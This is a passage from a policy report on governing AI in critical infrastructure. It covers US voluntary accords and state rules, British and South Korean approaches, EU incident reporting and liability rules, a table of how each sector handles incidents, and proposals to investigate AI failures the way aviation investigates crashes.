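ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the planned profile as a guide to practices for operators "to consider". NIST has invited companies and other interested people to help shape it, but no full draft seems to have appeared by early December. A good profile could save a small water company from inventing its own tests, but nobody could penalise the company for ignoring it.

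The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

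The accord covers the companies that supply AI, not the operators that install it. An audit of OpenAI could find weaknesses that matter to every customer, but it wouldn't check how a water company had connected an OpenAI model to its pumps.

Binding rules come mainly from sector regulators and the states. Grid companies must follow reliability standards, and most water suppliers serving more than 3,300 people must assess risks to their systems, including their computers. Neither obligation was written with AI in mind. In 2025, Montana addressed AI directly by requiring operators that let it control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that considers NIST's framework or a similar one. A state can give a voluntary guide like NIST's some legal weight by referring to it in this way. But AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a proposal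 to override state AI laws without creating new regulators. Unless Congress replaced those laws, operators could have fewer binding rules than they do now.

### Britain and South Korea

Britain has no general AI law. In 2023 the government gave existing regulators five principles to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and ways for people to challenge decisions. The nuclear regulator can demand much stronger evidence than the energy regulator, which suits the greater danger of nuclear power. But the principles give regulators no new powers. If a problem comes from a model supplier that no sector regulator oversees, each regulator can only put pressure on the companies it oversees.

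South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026 and covers "high-impact" AI in fields including energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport. Companies must manage risks, arrange human supervision and keep records of what they have done. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. A large company could easily afford the fine, so the law's effect will depend more on inspections and orders to fix problems.

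### What happens after something goes wrong

Rules differ especially widely between sectors on what happens after an accident. The table compares the main American rules. General-purpose AI has its own row because suppliers sell it to all the other sectors.

| Sector | Who must report | Who investigates | Outside audit | Approval of updates | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Airlines report accidents and serious incidents immediately | The NTSB, which is independent of the regulator | The regulator certifies the design but delegates much of the work | The regulator approves major changes | International airlines pay up to a limit without proof of fault |
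| Driverless cars | Companies report the most serious crashes within five days | The NTSB, in cases it selects | No federal requirement | No federal approval | Depends on state law |
| Refineries | Owners report serious chemical accidents within eight hours | The Chemical Safety Board, which is independent | Every three years, but company staff can do it | The company reviews its own changes | Workers' compensation and state law |
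| Power grids | Companies report major disturbances | NERC and FERC, which also set or enforce the rules | Regular audits, but not specifically of AI | The company controls its own changes | Customers' contracts often limit claims |
| Share trading | Exchanges report system failures, but ordinary brokers aren't covered by that rule | The SEC, which also enforces the rules | Brokers review their own controls each year | The firm does its own testing | Contracts and investor lawsuits |
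| Factory robots | Employers report deaths within eight hours and severe injuries within 24 | The workplace safety regulator, which also enforces the rules | No general requirement | No general requirement | Workers' compensation, usually without proof of fault |
| General-purpose AI | California requires large developers to report critical incidents | No dedicated body | Promised in the White House accord | None | Contracts and state law |

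The most serious gap is that nobody may connect incidents in different sectors that have the same cause. Suppose a refinery, a railway and a water company use the same AI model, and the supplier's update makes it sometimes misread gauges. The refinery reports a chemical release, the railway has a near miss and the water company replaces a damaged pump. The reports go to different agencies, or to nobody, and each company may treat its problem as a one-off.

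Suppose the fault affects 200 companies and causes each an average of one incident every two years. If the incidents are independent, a company has only a 9% chance of seeing two or more in a year, so most would never notice a pattern. An agency that collected all the reports would see about 100 a year, but it could connect them only if the reports named the model and its version.

The AI Act will partly fill this gap in Europe. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. For a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days. A six-hour blackout that hurt nobody might not count, because the power came back. The requirement also doesn't cover near misses or systems that aren't high-risk, such as the load forecast. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately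 report serious incidents, and Uuk notes that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026.

Europe also has new liability rules for products sold after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and let a court presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove one. This would help someone hurt by a neural network that only its maker can examine. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, so they wouldn't help a factory that lost a day's production in a blackout.

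### Why aviation-style investigation hasn't spread

When an airliner crashes, the NTSB investigates the cause, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it can't punish anyone. American law also bars people from using its conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages. This makes it easier for companies to cooperate and lets investigators criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. If the regulator had investigated the 737 MAX crashes alone, it would have had to examine its own decision to delegate work to Boeing.

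Pilots and mechanics can also report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA. If they report an accidental rule violation within ten days, the aviation regulator usually does not penalise them. Few other sectors in the table have anything as well established.

The model has spread a little, but these investigators depend on the government's goodwill. The Chemical Safety Board follows the model for refineries, although in 2025 the White House proposed closing the board. In 2022 the United States also created a Cyber Safety Review Board. It investigated major hacks but couldn't force companies to hand over evidence. The government dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese attack on telephone networks.

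Other sectors would find it hard to investigate AI failures as thoroughly as aviation investigates crashes. Airliner crashes are rare enough for investigators to spend a year or more on each, but doing that for every wrong answer from a language model would be too expensive. Evidence can also be harder to get. Airliners must carry flight recorders, but the records of a rented AI may be spread between the operator and its supplier, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version that caused the accident. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and a grid operator has security reasons not to publish every weakness.

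Incentives to share lessons from failures also differ between sectors. A crash can make passengers afraid of flying with any airline, so airlines benefit from learning why a competitor's aircraft crashed. A trading firm may profit from a competitor's mistakes and may not want to share its own.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act shows how a country could extend the aviation approach to AI. It provides for inspectors who investigate automated vehicle incidents to find the causes rather than assign blame. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed in 2024 that the government also collect reports of AI incidents from all sectors. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has suggested a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board.

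A new board for all AI would need experts on everything from aircraft to bond trading. It would be cheaper to start by giving existing investigators the right to obtain logs and old model versions from AI suppliers, and by collecting incident reports from all sectors in one place. Operators could then report near misses there in confidence. A small central team would look for faults that several sectors share, and leave the physical investigation of a burst pipe or a derailed train to sector specialists.
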